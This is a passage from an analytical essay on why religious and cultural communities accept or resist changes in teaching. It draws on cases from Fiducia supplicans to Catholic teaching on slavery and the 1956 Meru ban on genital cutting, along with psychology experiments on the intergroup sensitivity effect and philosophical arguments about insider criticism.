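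African bishops objected within days. On January 11 Cardinal Fridolin Ambongo of Kinshasa, president of the continent's association of bishops' conferences, announced that its members would not bless same-sex couples because they thought doing so would confuse the faithful and contradict African culture. The bishops of North Africa were more permissive. Ambongo had gone to Rome before publishing the statement, and Francis and Fernández had agreed to it. Francis later called Africa a special case.

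The doctrine office had itself ruled in 2021 that the church could not bless same-sex unions, because God "does not and cannot bless sin". Fernández distinguished blessing a couple from blessing a union, but parish priests who had defended the 2021 ruling had to adjust to this distinction less than three years later. The office had not put the new text to a vote of the world's bishops, although a synod had met in Rome two months before its release.

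Ambongo's bishops could also still dissent within the Church, an option the Society of Saint Pius X had given up. They declared their loyalty to the pope and declined to use a permission that no priest was bound to use. The bishops of a whole continent could therefore mostly set the document aside without anyone calling it schism.

### What the accepted changes had in common

The table compares these four decisions with the change on usury.

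| | Agreement among leaders | Preparation of members | Conduct beforehand | Reasons given | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usury, 1822–1917** | Theologians divided | Centuries of exceptions | Many already took interest | Few | Accepted |
| **Nostra Aetate, 1965** | 2,221 votes to 88 | Years of public debate | Little changed | Scripture, mainly Paul | Mostly accepted, with a lasting minority against |
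| **Humanae vitae, 1968** | Pope overruled most of his commission | Many expected the opposite | Many already used contraception | A long argument | Widely ignored |
| **Priesthood, 1978** | Unanimous | Promise that the bar would end someday | Little changed | None beyond revelation | Accepted, though old explanations survived |
| **Fiducia supplicans, 2023** | Bishops not polled | Opposite ruling in 2021 | Such blessings in a few countries | An argument about blessings | Declined in most of Africa |

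Unanimity among leaders best fits what happened. Where leaders visibly agreed, dissenters had no bishop or apostle to rally around, and those who left had to build their own church. The 1890 Latter-day Saint Manifesto against new plural marriages offers a rough comparison. Kimball repeats a claim that Wilford Woodruff signed it alone because his counselors would not join him, and notes that Woodruff had not put it to all the apostles. Polygamist groups broke away and still exist. But the Manifesto also affected people's marriages, whereas the 1978 revelation did not require white members to give up anything comparable.

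It is harder to say how much preparation matters. According to FAIR's *Lifting the priesthood ban*, an article by Latter-day Saint apologists, a committee of apostles under President McKay in the 1950s found no sound scriptural basis for the bar but judged that members were not ready for it to end. Nobody had asked the members. When the end of the bar was announced in 1978, nearly everyone was surprised, and members accepted it within days. They may have become ready in the meantime, or the apostles may have underestimated them all along. Members did already have the old promise that the bar would end one day.

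When believers have already changed their conduct, a ruling that permits the change is easier to accept, and one that forbids it fails. Rome told confessors not to trouble penitents who were already lending at interest, while Paul VI asked couples to stop using artificial contraception. Rulings like those on interest succeed partly because they ask so little of believers, so their acceptance shows more about the believers than about the authority's skill.

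Giving a reason seems to matter little for compliance. Paul VI argued his case at length, and most lay Catholics did not follow him, while the First Presidency gave no argument in 1978 and met almost no resistance. Reasons may matter more for what people go on believing. In 1965 the bishops supplied an argument from the apostle Paul that teachers could use in place of the old one. The First Presidency offered no replacement, and members kept the explanations they already had.

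These inferences are weak. Four features that can each be present or absent make sixteen combinations, but there are only five cases, all of them famous because of how they turned out. The features also tend to occur together, since leaders who agree tend to have spent longer preparing. Acceptance means different things across the five cases, from ordaining a man to holding an opinion about the crucifixion. The causation could also run backward, with leaders reaching unanimity mainly on changes that most members are already prepared to accept. Kimball worried about dissent in the American South before he acted, and bishops in a council have some idea of what their dioceses will accept.

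## Whether criticism is better accepted from insiders: the experiments

Psychologists can test whether the source of a criticism affects how people receive it. They give readers the same criticism of a group, but tell some that a member made it and the rest that an outsider did. If the two sets of readers react differently, the difference must come from the label. Historical cases cannot show whether members accepted a change because of who proposed it, since the person, the argument and the moment cannot be separated.

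People usually take criticism of their group less well from an outsider than from a member. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

### The Australian experiments

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, asked Australians to read a script in which someone praised or criticized Australia. Readers tolerated criticism surprisingly well when the speaker was Australian, but became defensive when the speaker was foreign. The same thing happened when the group was university students instead of a nation. In a further experiment, readers thought the insider's criticism more legitimate and constructive, and these judgments explained the difference in their reactions.

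This left open whether readers resisted the foreigner because they thought he did not know Australia or because they thought he did not wish it well. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three experiments to find out. According to the University of Queensland's news release *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), participants read an interview in which the speaker called Australians uncultured, racist toward Aboriginal people and intolerant of Asians. Half strongly disagreed when the speaker was English, compared with 5 percent when the speaker was Australian. A foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much resistance as one who had never been there.

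Readers' ratings of the critic's motives, not of the critic's experience, explained the gap in their reactions. Knowledge mattered only for insiders. An Australian who lacked experience of Australia could lose some of the goodwill that members normally get. If this holds for religions, a historian from outside a church will gain little with its members by showing how much she has read.

The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about labels, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could only ask readers what they thought of the motives. Some readers may have disliked the criticism first and then decided that the critic meant harm.

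### How large the effect is

Thürmer and McCrea (2021) point out in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* that most of the early experiments had too few participants to measure the effect reliably and relied on ratings that cost nothing to give. Later researchers recruited larger samples and made participants pay to punish a critic.

Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, studied 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four comments of just over 60 words that described a nation's people as difficult to work with. Two were about the participant's own nation and two about another, and software randomly matched the comments to their supposed authors. Participants rated each comment and its author, then decided how many tickets, from 0 to 12, the author should get in a prize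 draw worth about $50. For each decision, participants received five tickets plus half the number they awarded, so giving an author none meant passing up six tickets.

The table shows the insider's advantage as *d*, which measures a gap between averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Participants | Nation criticized | Comment seemed more constructive | Author caused less anger | Author got more tickets |
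|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | Their own | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| **Canada** | Another | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| **China** | Their own | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| **China** | Another | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Japan** | Their own | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| **Japan** | Another | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

People in all three countries preferred a compatriot's criticism of their own nation, and many paid to punish foreign critics. But the effects are modest. Who made a comment explained about 2 percent of the variation in how constructive people found it, and 1 percent or less on the other measures. The Queensland figures, with half the readers on one side and a twentieth on the other, suggest a much larger difference.

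Ten smaller experiments found that people will make other sacrifices to oppose outside critics. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution*, by Thürmer and McCrea, reports five of them, with 656 participants in all, in which people put off their own tasks to argue with an outside critic. In the other five, with 787 participants, people paid more to punish an outside critic than an inside one, but they did not do this in response to neutral comments. When participants had another way to affirm their group, they argued back less and did better on their tasks, which suggests that some of the hostility comes from a wish to repair the group's standing.

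The effect also appears between groups with a long history of conflict. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (White and colleagues, 2023) reports it among African American, European American and Latino students, and again in a sample of non-students. The size of the effect did not depend on how participants felt about the critic's race, so dislike of the other group is a poor explanation.

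### Bystanders object too

In Thürmer and McCrea's 2021 experiments, bystanders objected to an outsider's criticism of a group even more than the group's members did. The researchers had expected people to resist outside criticism only to defend their own group, so they predicted in advance that only those strongly attached to the criticized group would pay to punish the critic. Instead, people seem to follow a general rule that you may criticize your own group but should leave other groups alone. The Chinese results in the table are an exception, since bystanders there showed little anger and gave outsiders as many tickets as insiders.

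Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, tested this rule on a political dispute, the arrival of refugees in Europe. They asked 808 ethnic Dutch people to read about a man in Gouda, named either Johan Kok or Yusuf Hamdi, who had put up a window poster saying that either the Dutch or the refugees were "the problem". Participants agreed more with Kok when he blamed the Dutch (3.75 on a seven-point scale) than when he blamed refugees (2.96), which simple favoritism toward their own side would not predict. They leaned toward Hamdi when he blamed refugees, though that difference was only marginally significant.

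Overall, critics of their own group did better than outsiders (*d* = 0.36), and two further experiments found differences of 0.26 and 0.35. The overall difference means there is roughly a 60 percent chance that someone who reads an insider's poster agrees with it more than someone who reads an outsider's (50 percent would mean no difference). Even Kok's 3.75 was below the scale's midpoint of 4, so readers disagreed less with insiders but, on average, still did not agree with them.

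Unlike Hornsey and Imani, Adelman and Verkuyten found that perceived expertise explained part of the gap, alongside perceived constructiveness. But the two studies measured expertise differently. The Dutch participants judged whether the man was well informed about the refugee issue, while the Australians judged how much experience the critic had of their country.

In the third Dutch experiment, the Middle Eastern critic was a former refugee, which might have given him a special claim to speak about how the Dutch received refugees. When he blamed the Dutch, agreement with him averaged 2.75, compared with 3.47 for a Dutch critic with the same poster. Having suffered from the group's conduct did not make up for being an outsider. Jews in the 1960s were in a similar position when they asked bishops to give up the deicide charge. Cardinal Bea took advice from them, but cardinals and bishops made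 the case on the council floor.

### When a member's criticism loses its advantage

Critics from inside a group get the benefit of the doubt only while others believe they are committed to it. *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016) reviews experiments in which insiders lost this advantage because they seemed weakly attached to the group or had only just joined it. The anonymous book that bishops received in 1962 attacked the commitment of the converts around Bea. By alleging a Jewish fifth column among the clergy, it gave readers a reason to treat Catholic priests as outsiders.

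Reactions to criticism also depend on the audience. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticize their group in front of outsiders. In one experiment that Tan describes, students who expected others at their university to see their answers reacted more negatively to a critic from their own group than students who answered in private. Members of a congregation may therefore agree with a reformer more than they show in public.

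Tan, citing *United we stand* (Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois, 2010), says inside critics can also lose some of this tolerance when their group is in conflict with another. This is consistent with Chase Peterson's advice to Spencer Kimball in May 1978 that a lull in outside pressure was an opportunity to act.

Criticism from insiders can also hurt more. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes an experiment in which negative feedback upset participants more when it came from their own group than from another. But the feedback was about the participants themselves, and people presumably care most about their standing in their own group.

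Another theory predicts a "black sheep effect", in which people judge a member of their own group who breaks the rules more severely than an outsider who does the same, because the member embarrasses the group. Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, tested this in six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. Americans read about American or foreign basketball fans who had started a fight at the 2016 Olympics. French students judged a person, either their own age or 50, who had expressed contempt for homosexuals. Across all six experiments, people judged insiders and outsiders almost identically (*d* = -0.01, with a margin of error from -0.07 to 0.06).

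This null result does not count against the intergroup sensitivity effect, because the task was different. Bonetto and colleagues asked people to judge someone who had done wrong, such as a fan who throws a punch. In the sensitivity experiments, the speaker accuses the whole group of doing wrong, and readers must decide whether he means well. Readers don't have to make that decision about the fan, because he isn't criticizing the group.

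Religious reformers may publish arguments about a teaching or defy it. Lester Bush published an argument about where the priesthood bar came from, while Douglas Wallace ordained a Black man in defiance of it and was excommunicated. The six experiments are relevant to conduct like Wallace's, though nobody in them broke a rule that readers held sacred.

### How an outsider can soften criticism

*They Have a Point* (Ireland, Turner and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways for outsiders to reduce resistance to their criticism. The 827 participants, mostly college students in Georgia and Texas, read an interview in which a man criticized their racial group. White participants, for instance, read that white Americans had a serious problem with drug abuse. Some speakers from another race began with praise, and others also criticized their own race. The table gives the comments' average ratings on a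 seven-point scale, where higher is better.

| Speaker | African American readers | European American readers | Latino readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same race** | 3.88 | 4.16 | 3.83 |
| **Another race** | 2.40 | 3.67 | 2.44 |
| **Another race, also criticizing his own** | 2.79 | 3.56 | 2.60 |
| **Another race, praise first** | 3.24 | 4.36 | 3.61 |

Praise erased most or all of the gap for European American and Latino readers and a little over half of it for African Americans. The paper's comparison of the two outside speakers shows a clear improvement among African Americans, although its abstract describes praise as ineffective for them. Criticizing one's own race as well made no reliable difference, but an earlier study by Hornsey and others found that the same tactic worked between nations. In that study the speaker accused both countries of the same fault. Here each race faced different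 accusations, so a reader could easily miss any admission of shared guilt.

Neither tactic changed how willing readers said they were to act on the criticism, for example by volunteering for a drug prevention group, and neither did the critic's identity. Earlier research was more encouraging about outsiders. Rabinovich and Morton (2010), in *Who says we are bad people*, found that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism when doing nothing might make their group look bad. Concern for image does not always lead to reform, though. After the campus protests of the late 1960s, the Latter-day Saint church set up a public relations department and kept its bar on ordaining Black men for most of another decade.

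The subject of criticism may matter more than who makes it. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked people to recall criticism they had received at work about either their honesty or their skill. When the criticism was about skill, people thought better of the critic, felt more motivated to improve and more often reported changing their behavior than when it was about honesty. This was true whether the critic came from inside or outside their group.

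Criticism of a sacred teaching is nearly always moral in the end, but a critic can sometimes start by correcting a factual mistake. Jules Isaac accused Christians of teaching contempt, but he also pointed out that most Jews lived outside Palestine before Jesus was born, which no believer had to take as an insult. Rösler and colleagues, however, studied what employees remembered about their own conduct, and an employee can admit a mistake at work without revising a belief about God.

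### Concessions only an outsider can make

In the 2007 peace-deal surveys by Ginges and colleagues, an offer of money angered people with sacred values, while a symbolic concession softened them if the other side gave up something it held sacred itself. Both offers came from outsiders, so who made them cannot explain the difference.

Scott Atran, one of the researchers behind those surveys, also put such offers to political leaders, working with Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis. In a 2007 article in *Science*, they reported that Mousa Abu Marzook of Hamas rejected a deal that included substantial aid, saying that his people would not sell themselves for any amount. He was interested in an Israeli apology for the events of 1948 as a beginning, but did not think it would be enough. Benjamin Netanyahu showed some openness to Palestinian recognition of a Jewish state, on condition that it was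 sincere. These interviews fit the pattern in the surveys but add less evidence, because politicians have reasons to sound flexible to visiting academics.

Concessions of this kind give outsiders an opening that reformers inside the group lack, because a member cannot apologize on behalf of an adversary. At the council in 1964, Cardinal Ruffini sought a similar concession when he asked that Jews acknowledge that Jesus's condemnation was unjust. They never did, and the bishops passed the declaration anyway. An exchange of concessions may help two hostile groups reach an agreement, but a religious body can change its teaching without one.

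### Clergy and secular messengers

Clergy are insiders who also hold religious office, and believers may defer to that office. The political scientists Filip Viskupič and David Wiltse showed registered voters in South Dakota an endorsement of Covid-19 vaccines from a religious, medical or political leader. Among unvaccinated voters, only the religious leader's endorsement increased interest in getting the vaccine.

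Insiders who hold no religious office can also be persuasive. In a 2021 article, James Chu, Sophia Pink and Robb Willer reported showing 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians a vaccine endorsement by Francis Collins, who then directed the National Institutes of Health. Some participants also read that Collins and many other medical experts were religious. They trusted medical experts more than the others did and said they were more likely to get the vaccine. The effect was strongest among the most religious. Since the medical advice was the same, shared faith seems to have had some of the effect that shared nationality had in the Australian experiments.

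The political scientist Michele Margolis found that radio advertisements in which American evangelical leaders supported immigration reform increased support for it among evangelicals. In Maiduguri, Nigeria, where the insurgent group Boko Haram began, Graeme Blair, Rebecca Littman and colleagues played residents a radio message in which a religious leader called for the forgiveness of repentant fighters. Support for taking back a former fighter was 8 to 10 percentage points higher among these residents than among people who heard an unrelated message. Nobody heard the same appeal from a secular speaker, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the leader's religious position from the effect of what he said.

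The strongest evidence that clergy can change behavior comes from a trial of male circumcision, which reduces men's risk of catching HIV. Jennifer Downs and colleagues reported the trial in 2017. It covered 16 Tanzanian villages, all of which received the usual government health campaign. In eight of them, chosen at random, church leaders also attended a seminar where a Tanzanian pastor and a Tanzanian clinician explained circumcision in religious and medical terms. In those villages 52.8 percent of men were circumcised, against 29.5 percent in the others. Because the seminar relied on both teachers, the trial is evidence for cooperation between insiders and experts, not for clergy alone.

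Even a religion's highest leader cannot always persuade its members. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Pope Francis issued his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Knowing about the encyclical did not make people more concerned about climate change overall, and conservative Catholics tended to see the pope as less credible on the subject. The study compared surveys and was not an experiment, but it suggests that members who already disagree with a leader can come to see the leader as less credible instead of changing their minds.

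Female genital cutting is harder still, because campaigns against it often look like foreign attacks on a local culture. For a 2016 study in Sudan, Sonja Vogt, Charles Efferson and colleagues avoided using an outside critic by making films in which members of an extended family argue over whether to cut their daughters. One version dealt with health and purity, another with a girl's marriage prospects, and a third with both. All three improved viewers' attitudes toward uncut girls right after the screening, but only the combined version had a relatively lasting effect. The researchers did not test clergy or measure whether families stopped cutting.

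### From national criticism to doctrine

Religious doctrine raises a difficulty that most of these experiments leave out. An Australian can admit that Australians are racist without becoming less Australian, but a Catholic who admits that the church taught a serious error about Jews may also have to revise a belief about the church itself. In the experiments on religious groups, the critic usually faulted members' conduct, not a teaching that members believe God revealed. Members might resist an outsider much more strongly when the teaching is sacred, or it might matter less whether the critic is an outsider, because members would resist anyone.

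These studies also usually identify outsiders by nationality, race or name, which tells readers little about what the critic believes. A rabbi who criticizes Catholic teaching shares part of the Bible with his audience, while a secular philosopher may accept none of it as scripture. An experiment could vary the critic's membership, office and premises separately to find out which matters most to readers.

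The experiments also cover a much shorter time than a real revision does. Most participants read a short text and gave their opinion within minutes. Five years passed between Isaac's half-hour meeting with John XXIII and the final vote, and in that time a cardinal and a drafting staff reworked his criticism, drawing on an argument from Paul. By the time it reached a parish, it came from a bishop. The sensitivity experiments measure how members react when an outsider addresses them directly, but an outsider who persuades one well-placed insider may never have to address the rest.

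## Whether a change must come from inside to be legitimate

The experiments show that people often resist outside critics, but not whether those critics should have kept quiet. Someone who says that a religion must change from the inside may mean that only its own authorities can alter its teaching, that only insiders know it well enough to judge it, or that believers will follow nobody else. These claims are about legitimacy, correctness and acceptance respectively, and an argument for one may barely support the others.

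### Three arguments for insiders

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) argues that the best critics of a society belong to it. Every society has moral standards, and its rulers appeal to them when they claim to rule for the common good, making promises that they don't fully keep. A critic who shares those standards can point out where the rulers fall short, and they cannot dismiss her without giving up their own justification for ruling.

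A critic who brings standards from elsewhere must first persuade people to adopt them, and if they refuse, she may be tempted to manipulate or force them. Walzer puts the Bolsheviks in this group, and the summary at the bookseller Powell's also includes Jean-Paul Sartre, who called himself an enemy of his own people during the Algerian war. Walzer's "connected critic" keeps some distance too, but stands only "a little to the side" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

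Walzer's model of a social critic is the prophet Amos, who accused rich Israelites of selling the poor "for a pair of shoes". His listeners already knew their duty to the poor from their covenant with God. Walzer contrasts him with Jonah, who warned the foreign city of Nineveh that it would fall in forty days and appealed to no law that he and its people shared. Amos also judged foreign nations, but mainly for atrocities. Walzer concludes that a few basic rules, chiefly against violence, apply everywhere, so an outsider may invoke them, but he leaves it to members to hold people to the fuller standards of their own tradition.

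The Bible stories are more complicated than this. Nineveh repented at once when Jonah, a foreigner, preached there, while the priest at Bethel told Amos to go home. Amos came from the southern kingdom of Judah and was preaching in the northern kingdom of Israel. Walzer counts him as an insider because the two kingdoms shared a covenant, but the priest treated him as a foreigner.

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who became a Catholic in the 1980s, asked in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) how a tradition can change for good reasons if no neutral standard exists to judge it by. He argued that a tradition sometimes enters a crisis, when its methods stop producing answers and its usual arguments only expose more contradictions. Its members resolve the crisis by finding new concepts that solve the problem, explain why the old ones failed, and stay continuous with the tradition's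 defining beliefs. One of his examples is the fourth-century doctrine of the Trinity, which settled a long dispute over scripture using philosophical concepts.

Religious leaders can easily skip the second of these conditions. When Latter-day Saint leaders ended the priesthood bar in 1978, they did not explain how it had arisen, so by MacIntyre's standard they resolved only part of their crisis.

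Only someone who knows the tradition well can judge whether a solution meets all three conditions, but MacIntyre did not think that person had to be a member. He thought that a rival tradition can sometimes explain a tradition's failure better than its own members can, and that they should then admit the rival has won. To see this, someone has to learn the other tradition as thoroughly as a second native language. MacIntyre would therefore expect much more from an outsider who can think in Catholic terms than from one who has only read a summary of Catholic teaching.

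Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born scholar of Islamic law, made a more practical argument in the early 1990s. Human-rights law has few means of enforcement, so it depends on people who want their governments to obey it. People are more likely to want this if they believe their own religion or culture supports the law. Every culture contains competing readings of its norms. Powerful people promote the readings that suit them, but reformers can promote others. The reformers have to be local, because opponents can easily discredit a reading that foreigners sponsor. An-Na'im thought outsiders could help by defending reformers' freedom to speak and by arguing for the same standards at home.

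An-Na'im tested his method on amputation for theft, a punishment that the Qur'an prescribes. He concluded that believing Muslims could not let human judgment condemn a God-given penalty as cruel. Internal debate might therefore restrict amputation very tightly without ever rejecting it in principle. A human-rights advocate who adopts the method has to accept results like this one. An-Na'im wrote that reformers must win "cultural legitimacy", but he was mostly describing acceptance, since he was asking whether people would take the norm as their own.

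### Three arguments against

A claim's source does not determine whether it is true. Jules Isaac, whom Crane and Moore call an "insider-outsider", would have been just as right about the dispersion of the Jews if he had been a cardinal. The source can still be evidence of how far to trust a claim. Members of a religion know its texts better than outsiders do, but they also have more reason to conclude that their ancestors did nothing wrong.

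A second objection is that outsiders sometimes see a wrong that nearly everyone inside has learned to overlook. The history of Catholic teaching on slavery is the obvious place to check whether this has happened.

The third objection concerns people inside a tradition who cannot speak. Susan Moller Okin, a political theorist, raised it against both Walzer and MacIntyre in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Men wrote most of the texts that traditions treat as common property. Okin argued that where domination is deep enough, the people at the bottom may never have had the chance to form or voice a different view, so their apparent agreement may only reflect their lack of power. Walzer can answer that subordinate people usually have their own reading of the shared standards and that a connected critic should take it up, but this works only if the critic survives.

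Being an insider did not protect An-Na'im's teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha. Taha, a Sudanese religious thinker, taught that the Qur'an's universal message lay in its earlier verses, revealed in Mecca, and that many of the later rules had been meant for the seventh century. He was a Muslim arguing from the Qur'an, as the case for insiders recommends, but judges ruled that he was no longer a Muslim, and Sudan's government hanged him for apostasy in January 1985.

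### Slavery: who moved first

According to Noonan, the Catholic Church still taught in 1860 that a Catholic could own other people, command their labor without pay and sell them and their children. It also taught that owners had a duty to treat slaves humanely and that freeing them was a good deed. The apostle Paul had told slaves to obey, and the French bishop Bossuet reasoned that condemning slavery would mean condemning the Holy Spirit. The Jesuits of Maryland owned several hundred people, and in 1838 they agreed to sell 272 of them, many of them Catholics, to buyers in Louisiana.

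Noonan credits Quakers, Baptists, Methodists and Congregationalists with the fight against slavery in the English-speaking world, and the French Revolution with abolishing it in the French empire; the dates mostly support this account.

| Year | Outside Rome | In Rome |
|---|---|---|
| **1776** | Philadelphia's Quakers forbid members to own slaves | |
| **1794** | France abolishes slavery in its colonies (Napoleon restores it in 1802) | |
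| **1833** | Britain passes its abolition act | |
| **1839** | | Gregory XVI condemns the slave trade |
| **1865** | The United States abolishes slavery | |
| **1866** | | The Holy Office rules that buying and selling slaves is not against natural law |
| **1888** | Brazil abolishes slavery | Leo XIII praises emancipation in a letter to Brazil's bishops |
| **1890** | | Leo XIII calls slavery incompatible with human brotherhood |

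Dates alone do not prove influence, but there is direct evidence for one step. The review *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* reports that Protestant arguments persuaded Gregory XVI to act in 1839, with help from diplomatic pressure "not unconnected with British trade interests". American bishops still read him narrowly. John England, the bishop of Charleston, assured the American secretary of state that none of his fellow bishops thought the pope had condemned slavery in the United States. In 1841 Francis Kenrick, a bishop who wrote the first treatise on moral theology for Americans, declared that owning slaves was no sin against nature if they were treated humanely. He added that even if traders had brought Africans over unjustly, the passage of time had made the owners' title valid.

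Cardinal Dulles disputes this history in First Things. He points out that popes had protested enslavement since the start of European colonization. In 1435 Eugene IV ordered the release of enslaved Canary Islanders, in 1537 Paul III condemned the enslavement of American Indians, and in 1639 Urban VIII applied the same principles to the Portuguese colonies. Some Catholics, such as Daniel O'Connell, pressed for full abolition in the nineteenth century. On this reading, Gregory XVI was continuing a papal tradition and did not need to learn from Quakers.

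Other papal acts supported slavery. In 1452 Nicholas V authorized the king of Portugal to reduce Muslims and pagans to perpetual servitude. Noonan cites a 1548 decree in which Paul III, who had defended the Indians, approved the traffic in slaves in Rome and praised its benefits for farming. Dulles also concedes that no pope or council ever made "a sweeping condemnation of slavery as such". He still considers the teaching consistent because, following Jacques Maritain, he distinguishes absolute bondage, which is never justifiable, from milder servitude such as serfdom, which societies can abolish only by degrees. But American law allowed owners to sell an enslaved man's children, which is hard to describe as mild. The distinction may show that the formal teaching was consistent, but it doesn't show that Catholic authorities recognized the wrong of slavery as it was practiced as early as Quakers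 did.

Some Catholic insiders were already challenging the enslavement of Africans in the 1680s. In Havana early in the decade, two Capuchin friars, Francisco José de Jaca and Epifanio de Moirans, preached that the Africans there had been enslaved unlawfully and that owners must free them and pay for their labor. The authorities arrested both men and sent them to Spain. The historian Richard Gray describes how Lourenço da Silva, a man of African descent from the Portuguese world, took a complaint against the slave trade to Rome in 1684. Two years later the Holy Office condemned the trade's worst practices, including enslavement by force or fraud. The governments that profited from the trade ignored the ruling.

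These men argued from Catholic premises, as Walzer and MacIntyre would want. They seem to have been right, but they changed very little. The Quakers' history fits the insider model better. Benjamin Lay denounced slaveholding to his fellow Quakers in Pennsylvania. They expelled him in 1738 and banned slaveholding only after almost forty more years of argument inside the group. So Catholics eventually learned from outsiders who had first won the same argument within their own religious community.

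### Religious liberty and John Courtney Murray

Outside experience influenced the Catholic Church's official teaching on religious liberty through one well-placed member. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Catholic theologians taught that in ideal conditions the state should protect the true faith, and that it could tolerate other religions where suppressing them would do more harm. A Catholic textbook on politics still taught this to Americans in 1940.

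The United States made the theory look doubtful, because its government had no established church and Catholics there were free to worship and run their own schools. Noonan argues that Catholic minds were changed by this experience, which writers such as Alexis de Tocqueville described to Europeans, together with the memory of religious persecution and life under twentieth-century dictatorships. He does not idealize the American record, which included the persecution of Mormons and Jehovah's Witnesses.

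John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, turned the experience into a Catholic argument. Like Dulles after him, he held that earlier popes had condemned only states hostile to the church. The American constitution, by contrast, declared the government incompetent to judge religious questions and so left the church free.

In the mid-1950s Murray's superiors in Rome made him stop publishing on the subject, and he was absent from the council's first session in 1962. Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York had him brought in as an expert the following year, and Murray became one of the main drafters of the declaration on religious freedom. The bishops approved it by 2,308 votes to 70 on December 7, 1965.

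Archbishop Lefebvre's complaint about the declaration's sources has some historical basis, but it fails as an argument because an idea can be true even if it came through Locke. His charge that the declaration contradicted earlier popes was harder to answer. Murray admitted, when introducing the text to English readers, that the church was "late in acknowledging the validity of the principle".

Dulles disputes Noonan here too, remarking that Noonan's reading of the council is curiously close to Lefebvre's. He quotes Murray's judgment that the teaching since Leo XIII had undergone "an authentic progress, not a change of the faith". In his 2005 address to Vatican officials, Benedict XVI said the council had recovered a deep part of the church's own heritage, the witness of early martyrs who refused to worship as the state ordered. In the same speech he credited the American Revolution with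 offering a model of the modern state that Catholics could accept.

Dulles and Benedict may be right that the church already had the principle. If so, Americans still helped the church by reminding it of something it had neglected for well over a thousand years, which insiders had failed to do. Dulles and Benedict disagree with Noonan about how far the teaching moved, but both can accept that outside experience helped to move it.

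### The Meru ban of 1956

A change can also formally come from inside while the pressure for it comes from elsewhere. In the 1950s almost every girl in Meru, a district on the slopes of Mount Kenya, expected to undergo genital cutting as part of her initiation into womanhood. In April 1956 the Njuri Ncheke, a council of male elders, voted unanimously to forbid the practice, as the historian Lynn Thomas describes in *Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)* (1996).

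The British district commissioner, J. A. Cumber, made the first documented proposal. The colonial government had recently separated Meru's land from that of the neighboring Kikuyu, and in March he suggested that the local African council show its appreciation with a coffee tax and a ban on cutting. Kenya was under a state of emergency during the Mau Mau rebellion, when government forces often tortured and killed Africans. "No one could argue with the authority then," recalled David M'Naikiuru, a former headman. Other former officials remembered supporting the ban sincerely. Men educated at the Methodist mission supported it most warmly.

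Martha Kanini, whom officials had appointed in 1951, was the only woman on the district council. She remembered Cumber telling her not to speak because he wanted men to discuss the matter, but the minutes list her as absent.

Another problem was that the elders had never had the authority to regulate initiation. Older women organized it, and a woman gained authority in the community when her eldest child was ready to go through it. According to Luongo's *The Clitoridectomy Controversy in Kenya*, every party to an earlier dispute in the 1920s, including the missionaries, officials and political associations, called the practice a "woman's affair".

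Girls defied the ban at once. In one place they bought razor blades and went into the bush to cut each other while their parents listened to the headman announce it. People called them Ngaitana, "I will circumcise myself". Over three years the African Courts charged more than 2,400 people, of whom about 43 percent were fathers, 33 percent girls and 20 percent mothers. Fines ran from 50 to 400 shillings, when a shepherd might earn 50 a month. Headmen fined thousands more on their own account, often in livestock, which they ate. After a white settler complained to Barbara Castle, a British member of parliament, the governor of Kenya replied that the elders had acted "without any influence being brought to bear on them". The courts had stopped hearing cases by March 1959.

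The girls' defiance shows that a unanimous vote by recognized elders could fail to persuade the people it concerned. M'Naikiuru thought that fewer girls would have been cut without the ban, because Christianity was already spreading. The defiance is poor evidence, though, that the girls chose freely. Older girls taunted and beat younger ones, some of them eight or younger, into joining, and grandmothers shamed those who held back. Few understood what the operation involved, and older women often cut them a second time. The defiance also doesn't show that the practice was good. Genital cutting injures girls, and the colonial medical officer who warned of complications in childbirth was right to object, whatever Cumber's motives.

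In 1996 a Kenyan women's organization, Maendeleo ya Wanawake, tried another method in the same region. It worked with families who wanted to keep the seclusion, teaching and celebration of initiation but leave out the cutting. Forty years earlier, some headmen had sent defiant girls to the organization's classes as a punishment. A 2001 evaluation led by Jane Chege found that the new ceremony worked best where the community had already debated the practice. This finding fits An-Na'im's account, with women doing the debating.

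### Whose membership counts

The elders of Meru were insiders by birth and by office, but Kanini and the girls' grandmothers had a better claim to be insiders on the matter the elders were deciding.

Most religious bodies decide who counts by who holds office. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls (1997) accepts this within limits. He holds that a liberal state should not require churches to elect their bishops, but must never treat heresy or apostasy as a crime, so that members can always leave. The right to leave protects adults who have somewhere to go. It did not protect Catholics enslaved by the Maryland Jesuits, and it did little for a ten-year-old in Meru. For Black Latter-day Saints before 1978, leaving meant giving up hope of rites they believed they needed.

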